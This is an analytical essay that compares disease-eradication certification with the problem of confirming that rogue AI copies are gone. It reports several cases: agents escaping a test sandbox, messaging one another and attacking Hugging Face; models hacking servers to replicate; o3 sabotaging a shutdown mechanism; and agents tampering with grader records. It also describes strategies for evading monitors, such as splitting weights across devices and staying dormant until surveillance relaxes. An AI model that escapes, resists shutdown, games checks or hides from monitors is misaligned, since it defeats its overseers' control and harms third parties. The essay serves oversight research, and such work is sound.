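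There are reasons to doubt the committee's independence. FAO's proceedings also list William Taylor, one of the seven members, as part of the secretariat of FAO's eradication programme. The committee's instructions included drafting a declaration of freedom for mid-2011, even though it was supposed to decide whether that declaration was true. FAO announced the end of its field operations in October 2010, three months before the committee's last meeting.

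It would be unfair to conclude from these that the committee was wrong, given how long it had been since anyone detected the virus. The committee concluded that rinderpest no longer circulated freely and that virus in laboratories remained a threat. But a commission that found a serious gap in January 2011 would have been under a lot of pressure to call it small.

### Polio's three levels

Polio certification goes through three levels. In each country, a national committee of experts from outside the polio programme reviews the evidence and reports on it every year. A regional commission examines the reports from all countries in its WHO region. The global commission, made up of the regional chairs, decides whether a type of wild poliovirus has been eradicated worldwide.

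The smallpox programme learned to keep nationals off its commissions, but polio certification starts with a committee of the country's own nationals. They know their health service and can follow it for decades, whereas a smallpox commission had three weeks. They may also be more reluctant to embarrass their government, so much depends on whether the regional commission is willing to send back a national report it finds inadequate.

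When the global commission declared wild poliovirus type 2 eradicated in 2015, it cited government reports and evidence from the polio laboratory network and surveillance systems. The virus was last detected in 1999, in Aligarh, northern India. Type 2 is the hardest type to notice because it paralyses the smallest share of the people it infects. But by 2015 it had gone undetected for 16 years, far longer than the waits of about two years that models gave for vaccine-derived type 2 in Nigeria.

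The case for certifying the eradication of type 3 poliovirus in 2019 was similar, but less time had passed since the last detection, which was in northern Nigeria almost seven years earlier.

The African regional commission certified its region free of all wild poliovirus on 25 August 2020, four years after the last cases in Borno, Nigeria. It had reviewed documents on surveillance, vaccination and laboratories from all 47 countries in the region, and its members had checked them on field visits. Nigeria's evidence was the most important, because the virus had already circulated undetected once in Borno's inaccessible areas. The four-year wait was slightly longer than Kalkowska and Thompson's most pessimistic estimate for Borno.

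### What each declaration allowed people to stop doing

A commission should demand more proof when its verdict will lead people to take a bigger risk. Smallpox certification let every country stop vaccinating. At the end of 1979, 103 countries still vaccinated routinely, and two years later only seven did, according to *Post-Eradication Operations*, the chapter of the smallpox history on the years after the declaration. If the Global Commission had been wrong, the virus would have been spreading among more unprotected children every year.

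Rinderpest was different because countries had already stopped vaccinating to collect evidence that the virus was gone, so by 2011 the world had taken the main risk. Five years without vaccination had also left plenty of calves for any surviving virus to infect.

Of the three polio decisions, a mistake about type 2 would have been by far the most dangerous, because only that declaration led countries to remove a strain from the oral vaccine. More than 150 countries switched to a vaccine without type 2 in April and May 2016. Type 3 stayed in the vaccine after the type 3 declaration, and African countries kept vaccinating after the 2020 decision.

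A correct verdict can be a poor basis for a decision that depends on more than the verdict covers. The commission seems to have been right about wild type 2, but the safety of the switch also depended on vaccine-derived type 2 strains, which kept spreading among children who no longer received the type 2 vaccine.

### When another search is not worth its cost

People who try to eradicate invasive plants have the same problem, because a few seeds may survive where nobody has looked. In *Optimal eradication* (2006), Regan and colleagues proposed that a programme keep surveying until the next survey would cost more than the loss it can be expected to avert. They argued against declaring success at an arbitrary level of confidence, such as 95% or 99%.

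Let q be the probability that the species is still there, L the loss if the programme wrongly declares it gone, and c the cost of a survey. Suppose that each survey that finds nothing multiplies q by r. Another survey is worth doing as long as:

L × q × (1 − r) > c

Suppose that the species was certainly present at the start, that each clean survey halves the probability that it remains (r = 0.5), and that a mistake would cost as much as 1,000 surveys. After n clean surveys, the expected loss is 1,000 / 2ⁿ, measured in surveys:

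| Clean surveys | Probability that the species remains | Expected loss | Loss that the next survey averts | Surveys plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 31.3 | 15.6 | 36.3 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 7.8 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 3.9 | 2.0 | 11.9 |
| 9 | 0.2% | 2.0 | 0.98 | 10.95 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10.98 |
| 12 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12.2 |

A ninth survey would reduce the expected loss by about twice what the survey costs, so it is worth doing. A tenth would reduce it by slightly less than the survey costs. The programme should therefore stop after nine and accept a chance of about one in 500 that it is wrong to declare eradication.

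The number of surveys needed depends little on the loss from a mistake. If that loss were equal to a million surveys instead of 1,000, the programme would need only ten more. The quality of the surveys matters much more. If each one cut the probability that the species remained by only a tenth, the programme would need 44 for the original loss of 1,000, and it would stop with that probability at about 1%.

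This assumes that every survey can find what the earlier ones missed. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the species is on land that no surveyor can enter. Under the rule, the programme still stops after nine surveys, but an expected loss equal to the price of about ten surveys remains, and searching elsewhere cannot reduce it. The programme should therefore be willing to pay almost ten times the price of a survey to get onto that land. For a polio commission, the same reasoning favours spending on access to closed districts over waiting another year.

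The rule is harder to apply to a disease, because somebody has to estimate L. For smallpox, each extra year of caution also meant another year of vaccination, which used money and staff and occasionally killed people through complications. That is a reason to stop sooner than survey costs alone would suggest.

Preparing for a mistake also reduces the harm it would do. The Global Commission recommended that WHO keep enough smallpox vaccine for 200 million people, and by the end of 1985 it had enough for about 300 million. Storing and testing the vaccine cost only US$24,000 a year, although WHO had to move its New Delhi stock to Switzerland after the depot flooded. With vaccine ready, an undetected outbreak would probably have killed far fewer people, which made it more reasonable to stop vaccinating on the evidence available.

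### The watch after 1980

Certification didn't end the search for smallpox. WHO kept its international register of rumours, and between January 1980 and December 1986 it received 131 reports of suspected cases. All were false alarms:

| What investigators found | Reports |
|---|---|
| Chickenpox | 54 |
| Mistaken reports in the news media | 42 |
| Measles | 19 |
| Other skin diseases | 16 |

Most rumours never reached WHO headquarters. India alone investigated about 2,000 between 1980 and 1984, and its reference laboratory found no smallpox virus in the 79 specimens it tested.

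WHO advised governments not to vaccinate anyone in response to a rumour of smallpox until an experienced doctor had examined the patient and an electron microscope had shown poxvirus particles. Some health officials who doubted that smallpox was gone had wanted to start vaccinating as soon as they heard of a suspected case. A few such campaigns could have undone much of the benefit of certification, even if every suspected case turned out to be chickenpox.

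Some of the rumours were easy to settle. In November 1984, *Newsweek* listed smallpox among the diseases in famine-stricken Ethiopia, and health staff there found the cases were measles. In London in 1985, archaeologists opened a coffin containing the well-preserved body of someone who had died of smallpox in about 1840. The authorities closed the site and vaccinated three students, but the laboratory in Atlanta couldn't grow any virus from the scabs.

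A case in Kenya was more worrying, given what had happened in China. In November 1983, a traditional healer died three days after he developed a rash. Investigators thought he might once have been a variolator and have infected himself with old material. But his young son had recently had chickenpox, and the Atlanta laboratory found the same kind of virus in the father's scabs. *Post-Eradication Operations* praises the speed of this diagnosis, but WHO heard about the patient on 18 November and got the result on 21 December. If he had had smallpox, the people he infected could have been infecting others by then.

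The number of rumours reaching WHO fell from 31 in 1980 to ten in 1986, perhaps partly because people were forgetting what smallpox looked like. In 2010 and 2011, veterinary officials told FAO that farmers and vets were quickly losing their knowledge of rinderpest too. But forgetting could not have hidden smallpox for long once it reached unvaccinated children. By 1986 there were hundreds of millions of them, and infection among them would soon have caused outbreaks too large to mistake for chickenpox.

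## What signs rogue AI copies would give, and who would see them

When WHO heard a rumour of smallpox after 1980, a doctor could examine the patient for known signs of the disease and a laboratory could test for poxvirus. People who want to know whether a rogue AI population exists, or is gone, first have to decide what counts as a member of it.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weight files to a suitable computer has a second working model. An AI agent is a model plus its instructions, its notes and a harness, the software that lets it run commands.

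### What would count as a case

The narrowest definition would count only exact copies of particular weights. Investigators could easily apply it by comparing any file they found with the original, but a copy with one changed number would not match. A broader definition would also cover descendants, such as a retrained version or a smaller model trained on the original's answers. The broadest would count any agent that follows the same instructions and uses the same notes, whatever model it runs on.

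| What counts as a case | What "gone" would mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of particular weights | That file runs nowhere without permission | Misses copies with even slight changes |
| A copy or a modified descendant | No model derived from the original runs without permission | Nobody can say how much change makes a new model |
| An agent with the same instructions and notes | No model anywhere is carrying on the same work | A few pages of text are enough to start it again |

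A search for a particular model's weights can miss other AIs that the model has installed. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 break into a test server and install a working AI there. Opus had no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model that anyone can download. A search of that server for copies of Opus would have found none.

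The other event happened inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents in a security test left stolen key material in a shared store of software. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access. Deleting every copy of the earlier model would not have prevented this.

"Gone" is hardest to define for open weights, which developers publish for anyone to use. A copy of Qwen on someone's server is normally just a product in use. Even if investigators removed every rogue copy, someone could download the weights and start a new one the next day. As with rinderpest, the risk of reintroduction limits confidence in eradication, and that risk may be far higher for open weights.

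A workable definition therefore has to include whether humans control the copies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". This is probably the best basis for a case definition, because it covers agents running on any model and excludes lawful copies.

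A rogue AI copy is also harder to recognise than a case of smallpox. A laboratory could identify smallpox from a scab without knowing anything about the patient. But the same Qwen file can be an ordinary product on one server and a rogue copy on the next, and investigators may have to ask the servers' owners which one they have. Investigators would need a category between ordinary and rogue, like "rinderpest compatible", for agents that nobody has yet claimed.

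### What a running copy gives away

Air and colleagues list four signs of an AI that is copying itself: large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors (the chips that run most AI models), new programs for running a model, and scanning of the network for other machines. A copy that rents its computer also has to pay for it. The records of these signs are in different hands:

| Sign | Who has the record | What the record can miss |
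|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of graphics processors | Cloud companies for the machines they rent out, other owners for their own | Ordinary AI work looks much the same, and few people monitor a home computer |
| Transfer of the weights | The owners of both machines, and network companies in between | It happens once for each copy, and AI companies move such files every day |
| Scanning and break-ins | The victims, if they keep logs and read them | A copy that already has a computer may not break into another |
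| Payments for computing | Cloud companies and banks | Payments from a stolen account look like the customer's own, and stolen computing costs nothing |
| The agent's reasoning and commands | The company that runs the model | A copy on its own machine doesn't report to that company |

The transfer should be the easiest sign to notice. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Even if the transfer had taken the full hour, it would have averaged about 260 megabits per second. Afterwards, the model runs entirely on the new machine and may need very little network traffic.

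Payments for rented computers would continue for longer. The smaller Qwen models run on one A100 graphics processor, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent, or roughly $9,000–18,000 a year. A copy with no income would soon lose a rented machine. But these models are small enough to run on a powerful home computer, whose owner might notice only a slow machine and a higher electricity bill.

Each record covers only one company's customers, network or machines. Nobody seems to know what share of the world's suitable computers the records cover together, so nobody can calculate the sensitivity of a worldwide search. A hypothetical example shows why gaps in coverage matter more than average coverage.

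Suppose there are ten rogue copies: four on rented machines, four on hacked company servers and two on home computers. Each month, someone has a 20% chance of recognising each rented copy and a 10% chance of recognising each copy on a hacked server. Nobody is watching the home computers. The probability that all ten copies go unnoticed for a month is 0.8⁴ × 0.9⁴, or 27%, so a search would almost certainly find at least one within six months. But if investigators then removed all eight copies they could detect, they would find nothing in later months even though two copies were still running.

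Waiting would not help with those two. Unlike a virus, which has to keep infecting new people to survive, a copy can run on the same machine for years without making another.

### The replication experiment of May 2026

Air and colleagues tested whether an AI could copy itself by breaking into another computer. In most runs, they set up two isolated compartments on a server with graphics processors. One held the agent and the other held a website with a planted security flaw. They told the agent to break in, find login details and install a complete working copy of a model and its harness, then gave it no further help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a test question.

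| Model that carried out the attack | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
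| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models all installed the larger Qwen model, while the Qwen models copied themselves. This weakens the paper's claim that the small Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4, because Qwen3.6-27B had a smaller set of files to move. There were also so few runs that either model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to about 50%. The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 in nine months, however, is too large to be chance.

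Refusals lowered the totals a lot, especially for GPT-5.4, but they are a weak barrier. The Qwen models often complied when the researchers described the same task as a competition or a safety test. Anyone with a model's open weights can also retrain it to stop refusing.

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies. When a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attacked a second server, it succeeded in 9% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and the figure for the third server was 6%. In a separate demonstration, they rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second and installed a copy, which did the same to the third, and the chain reached the fourth in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This single demonstration proves that such a chain can happen but doesn't show how often it would.

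The researchers had deliberately made the targets easy. Each had one simple flaw, none of a company's usual defences, and login details stored where an intruder could get them. The agents also had the target's address, and the machine behind it had the processors and disk space that the model needed, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that an agent can both reach and break into.

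As in the polio calculation, let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes. If each copy finds one suitable target and succeeds 33% of the time, R is 0.33 and the population soon stops growing. With four targets, R is about 1.3 and the population grows. A smallpox patient could infect others for only a few weeks, whereas a copy can keep trying until someone switches it off, so R also depends on how quickly people notice it. According to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite, the median company took ten days to detect an intrusion. A chain as fast as the one across three continents would have time for about 270 steps in that time, though it would almost certainly run out of easy targets first.

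Air and colleagues conclude that once an agent starts replicating outside where its operators launched it, its copies would form a growing population that "no one can easily shut down". They did not test this, since nobody tried to defend the target machines or trace the copies, and the researchers ended the chain of replication themselves. Their argument is still sound within its limits, because each copy has its own weights and harness. Switching one off has no effect on the others, so every owner of an infected machine would have to act.

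The experiment also tested only ability, since the agents were instructed to hack the servers. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute's measure of AI systems' ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute saw no system try to replicate spontaneously. Developers nevertheless have fewer formal reasons to check than they once did. Anthropic has removed autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

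### What METR found inside the companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This seems at first to contradict the claim that nobody could easily shut down a rogue population.

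The two claims are compatible because they concern different places. METR looked at agents on a company's own computers, where the company keeps the logs, can read the agents' reasoning and can turn everything off. Air and colleagues wrote about copies on strangers' computers. Together, the claims suggest that the best chance to find a rogue population is before it leaves the company that made it.

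METR's conclusion also rules out only a large hidden deployment, much as a herd survey with a design prevalence of 1% can miss infection rarer than that. Certifying that nothing remains would require ruling out very small deployments too. METR's conclusion assumes an active investigation, which starts only when somebody already suspects something.

Some of METR's evidence came from a test in which one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a rogue AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software did not read the researcher's private notes, and METR believes it would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had. An AI model plans in written reasoning that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. The test is good evidence about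 agents whose reasoning the company records, but it doesn't apply to a copy on a home computer.

Concealment is the biggest difference between rogue AI and a disease. The smallpox virus could not react to a search, though officials sometimes hid cases. An AI agent might notice a search and become less active, so a fall in detections could mean fewer copies or less active ones. METR found that agents were still much weaker at stealth, and at anticipating an opponent, than at engineering work. OpenAI found that some of its agents had tried to tamper with records of their work to fool automated graders, but none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its monitors read.

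METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) is a running list of cases in which agents exceeded their instructions or deceived people. In 25 of them, an agent did both. No agent in these 25 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is encouraging, but an agent that did erase the evidence would probably not be on the list. Poliovirus sequencing likewise cannot detect chains of infection that surveillance misses completely.

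METR depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could remove confidential details from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The finding applies to the agents of early 2026, and by July OpenAI was running newer ones. METR tentatively plans another assessment for late 2026.

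### How long the Hugging Face attack took to notice

The best evidence about detection in practice comes from an incident that July. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work without direct internet access, but they got out through Artifactory, the shared store of software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to the test. The agents also left messages for each other in Artifactory.

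| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent posts the first known message to other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory stops working, and staff who are repairing it find unusual activity |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online |
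| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's computers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that unknown AI agents have attacked it |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool raises an alarm about a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents may have attacked Hugging Face |

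Hugging Face noticed the break-in within about five days. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in with its own agents, and had opened its first security investigation 54 days after the first message on the board. That investigation began because the agents' activity had stopped Artifactory from working, and staff might not have looked if the agents had used it more lightly.

OpenAI already had an important clue in May. It says the leaders who handled the July investigation did not know about the message board, although another team had seen agents using it. They therefore fixed the security flaws they had found and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Sensitivity depends on every step from the first sign to the person who can act on it. Here the warning did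 not reach the right people, much as Afghanistan's polio samples went months without reaching a laboratory.

Hugging Face, by contrast, had recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions but could not tell which model was behind them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether it was a commercial model or one with open weights. As SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains, only OpenAI could supply that information. Hugging Face had no equivalent of poliovirus sequencing that could identify the model from the agents' actions.

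The two companies made the connection partly by accident. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys that it had found in its own investigation, and learned that the company had already cancelled them. The attack was easy to notice, it harmed a company that watches its systems closely, and the agents left behind credentials that both sides could recognise. A population of rogue copies that avoided notice and harmed nobody would leave investigators far less evidence to match.

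OpenAI has since expanded the software that monitors its agents' reasoning, and claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents planned openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its methods after studying this incident, so catching the same agents is an easy test. A fairer test would use an attack the designers had not seen.

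### How anyone knew that nothing remained

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had "eradicated the attacker's foothold" in the affected parts of its network. It had closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. It made a stronger claim about its own software packages, saying it had checked them and found them clean.

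"Eradicated" was too strong a word, because one victim could not establish that the agents were gone everywhere. They were still running at OpenAI, and three days later they gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines. In disease terms, Hugging Face had eliminated the attackers from its own systems, but it did not know where they had come from or whether they still existed.

OpenAI could do more, because it owned the computers the agents ran on. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They then began to rebuild the compromised systems from scratch, which is often better than searching because it also removes things that nobody has found.

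Rebuilding a machine removes only what is on that machine. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, the agents were back on the internet within 47 hours. The rebuild had wiped the message board and closed one route to the internet, but the same kind of agents kept working on the same tests and found another route.

By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every process that used the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, the company shut down one more, a saved version of a model from that family. It had been handling little traffic, which would have made it easier to miss. The search had overlooked this copy for up to six days, even though OpenAI had built the models, had full access to the machines and had outside experts helping. OpenAI does not suggest that the copy did anything wrong, but its late discovery is a useful measure of how thorough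 the search was, much as the unrecorded outbreaks in Ethiopia were.

Outsiders have not fully checked the clean-up. OpenAI asked two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the missed warnings in May or the search for remaining copies. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's word that everything is now shut down. A smallpox commission would have chosen some places to inspect before accepting a country's claim that it was free of the disease.

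### Conficker and Emotet

There is a longer record of attempts to remove copies of ordinary malicious software from other people's computers. Conficker, a worm that began to spread between Windows machines in late 2008, made infected machines regularly contact certain internet addresses for instructions. Security companies and researchers took over many of those addresses, so they could count the infected machines that were still making contact.

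Hundreds of thousands of machines were still reporting years later, long after Conficker's makers seemed to have abandoned it. Their owners had little reason to clean them, because the worm was no longer doing anything they would notice. Even this count was approximate, because several machines in an office can share one internet address, one machine can use several addresses in a week, and a machine that is switched off doesn't report.

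In January 2021, police forces in several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a program that criminals used to break into computers and install other malicious software. In April they used their control of the network to delete Emotet from most of the infected machines. A count soon afterwards would have found very few infections left. But the code and some of the people who could use it had survived, and by November Emotet was spreading again. Criminals had installed a new version on machines already infected with a different malicious program, TrickBot.

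Investigators could count Conficker and disable Emotet because infected machines had to contact a server for instructions. Each copy in the experiment by Air and colleagues carried its own instructions, so investigators would have no central address to take over and no automatic count of the copies left. A single AI copy left running after a takedown might also be able to start spreading again by itself, whereas Emotet needed criminals to bring it back.

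## Dormant copies, and what could be certified instead

Emotet returned because its code survived outside the machines that police had cleaned. A rogue AI could survive in the same way, as a dormant copy, which is a set of weights that is stored but not running. A dormant copy uses no processors, sends no traffic and does not break into other systems, so even a perfect search for these activities would miss a population that had stopped running.

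### Where the comparison with a virus fails

A virus can persist only by infecting new hosts, so every month without a case is evidence that it is gone. But a drive holding an AI model's weights could sit in a drawer for years and still be readable, without any copying for anyone to notice. One cheap drive is enough, since *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about a terabyte.

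A copy hidden on other people's devices would be less durable than the drive in the drawer, which doesn't have to spread to survive. Suppose an AI splits its weights into 1,000 pieces and stores each piece on five phones or laptops, and that owners wipe or replace 20% of the devices every year. The chance that every piece still exists is about 73% after one year but only 0.2% after two. A better scheme that could rebuild the file from any fifth of the stored data would last about seven years. To last longer, a program would have to keep moving pieces to new devices, much as a virus has to keep spreading, and somebody might notice.

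Repeated searches also help less if they share a blind spot, and the monitoring of AI agents has this problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and reliably caught only eight. It therefore caught at least 23% of attacks in an average trial. If it had an independent 23% chance of catching each attack in each trial, only about three of the 40 would have escaped all ten, but 20 did.

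An AI agent might also react to a search. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, reports that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. This is evidence that a model can act against an attempt to stop it, though not that it would hide from investigators. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. If so, a search that catches every test agent could still miss real ones.

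### Why a perfect watch can stop at 83%

Suppose that after a takedown there is an even chance that a rogue population survives somewhere. If it does survive, there is a 20% chance that all its copies are dormant. Suppose also that investigators detect any active copy without fail. The sensitivity of their search is then 80%, and Bayes' theorem gives:

P(absent | nothing detected) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

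Out of 1,000 such takedowns, 500 leave nothing behind, 400 leave active copies that investigators find, and 100 leave only dormant copies. Investigators therefore get 600 clean results, 100 of which are wrong. If the dormant copies stay dormant, ten more years of perfect surveillance will produce the same 600 clean results.

The 20% is only an assumption, since nobody has studied a real rogue population that went dormant. The answer depends heavily on it:

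| Chance that a surviving population is wholly dormant | Confidence in absence, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 20% | 36% | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 69% | 95% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

Better detection of active copies cannot raise any of these figures, because the table already assumes perfect detection. To justify higher figures, a commission would need evidence about stored copies or a good reason to think complete dormancy is unlikely.

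Waiting helps if dormant copies sometimes wake, meaning that someone or something starts to run them. The next table starts from the 83% above and assumes that investigators immediately detect any population that wakes:

| Chance each year that a dormant population wakes | After 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 95% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 86% | 89% | 94% | 98% |
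| 5% | 84% | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| It wakes only when the watch is relaxed | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

A large dormant population might be easier to detect than a small one if its copies wake independently. If 100 copies each had an independent 5% chance of waking in a year, at least one would almost certainly wake in the first year. But copies that wait for the same event would all wake together or not at all, so 100 of them would be no more likely than one to produce a waking in a given year.

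If the population wakes only when surveillance is relaxed, a clean record is not evidence that it is gone, because the record would be clean either way. Authorities could test for it by relaxing restrictions in one region while secretly keeping full surveillance there, much as countries stopped rinderpest vaccination to find out whether the virus was gone. If a dormant population had a 50% chance of responding, a clean result would raise confidence that no such population exists from 83% to 91%. Repeating the test would add less, because a population that had seen through the first attempt would probably see through the second. Governments would also be deceiving the public about the restrictions, which could damage the trust the commission needs.

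### Neutralizing the threat before lifting containment

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how an AI could prepare to wake at that moment. The paper separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from threat neutralization, which eliminates it. Authorities might contain an AI by shutting down data centres, networks or power. Containment can succeed even if the AI survives, as long as it cannot act.

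In Gruetzemacher's example, the AI splits its weights among consumer devices before authorities contain it, and leaves behind a small program with the passwords or keys to those devices. The program monitors news reports and other communications for signs that authorities are relaxing containment. When it finds them, it sends the stored model a prompt the AI wrote beforehand, and the devices begin to run the model together. Gruetzemacher concedes that the computation and delays might be excessive, and that gaining access to so many devices would take long-term planning.

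Parts of this hypothetical example would be fragile. The stored pieces would disappear as people replaced their devices. Somebody could also find the small program, because it would have to keep running, though a program that reads the news looks much like ordinary software. A simpler version would replace the program with a person who has a drive, reads the news and decides when to plug the drive in.

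Gruetzemacher therefore argues that authorities must neutralize the threat before they lift containment, or they will face the same threat again. Against an AI that works to undermine human control, they should keep each restriction until they have verified that it is safe to lift. Systems should run in a "safe mode" for checks before they come back into use. But the paper leaves verification outside its scope, so it doesn't explain how authorities could establish that the threat is gone.

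Authorities could avoid needing that verdict by leaving some of the containment in place indefinitely, perhaps by restoring power but keeping networks disconnected. Gruetzemacher expects the AI would then stay quiet and people would be very tempted to reconnect. The only way the paper gives to reach "nearly complete confidence" that the threat is gone is to replace the infrastructure, including the networks and computers. OpenAI did this on a far smaller scale when it rebuilt its compromised systems. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do it unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival. Even after replacement, somebody could bring the AI back by restoring an old backup onto a new machine.

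### What global countermeasures could do

Governments might hope for a weapon that works everywhere at once, so that nobody has to find each copy. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, examines three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens people on a huge scale.

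One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50–100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, nobody can predict the damage without trying it, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Devices connected to long cables would be damaged most, so an unplugged drive indoors would be among the most likely to survive.

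Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organizations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If all 12 shut their servers down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would be harder, because there are more than 1,500 active exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would then have to eradicate it another way, without the internet to coordinate their work.

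The last option is to release other AI tools. "Hunter/killer" AI would search computers for the rogue AI and remove it, and "digital vermin" would spread quickly and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Vermeer considers these tools more promising but highly speculative. They would have to break into machines and spread, so authorities might later need to certify that their own tools were gone too. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch but treats it as optional, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

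Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is very important. These conclusions are reasonable but cover only fast, global measures that one country could take alone. They do not rule out a slower response by many countries, which might cut power to particular data centres. Gruetzemacher agrees that eradication would be hard, but his support is not fully independent because he reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it.

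Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are more optimistic about an AI that has reached only a few data centres, because authorities could easily find them and switch them off. If it had spread to many home computers, they think tracking it down could be "effectively impossible".

### How much a stored copy matters

Stored weights do nothing until someone or something runs them, so a world with one forgotten copy on a drive might be safe enough. The copy may also become less dangerous over time, as software companies fix the flaws it could exploit and defenders get newer AI. A smallpox sample in a freezer, by contrast, becomes more dangerous every year because fewer people are immune.

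Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if it does not raise confidence in absence. If the harm a woken copy could do halves every year, then after five years the chance that the population in the example above survives is still 17%, but the expected harm is about 3% of what it was. In the stopping rule for invasive plants, this would reduce the loss from a mistake without changing the probability of one.

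Weights alone may also not be enough to bring back the same agent. *How to Count AIs* argues that whatever has a coherent set of goals may include shared memory, context or a group of smaller agents. If so, running the old weights without these might produce an ordinary model. But a few pages of notes are much easier to store than a terabyte of weights, and the prompt in Gruetzemacher's example would serve the same purpose.

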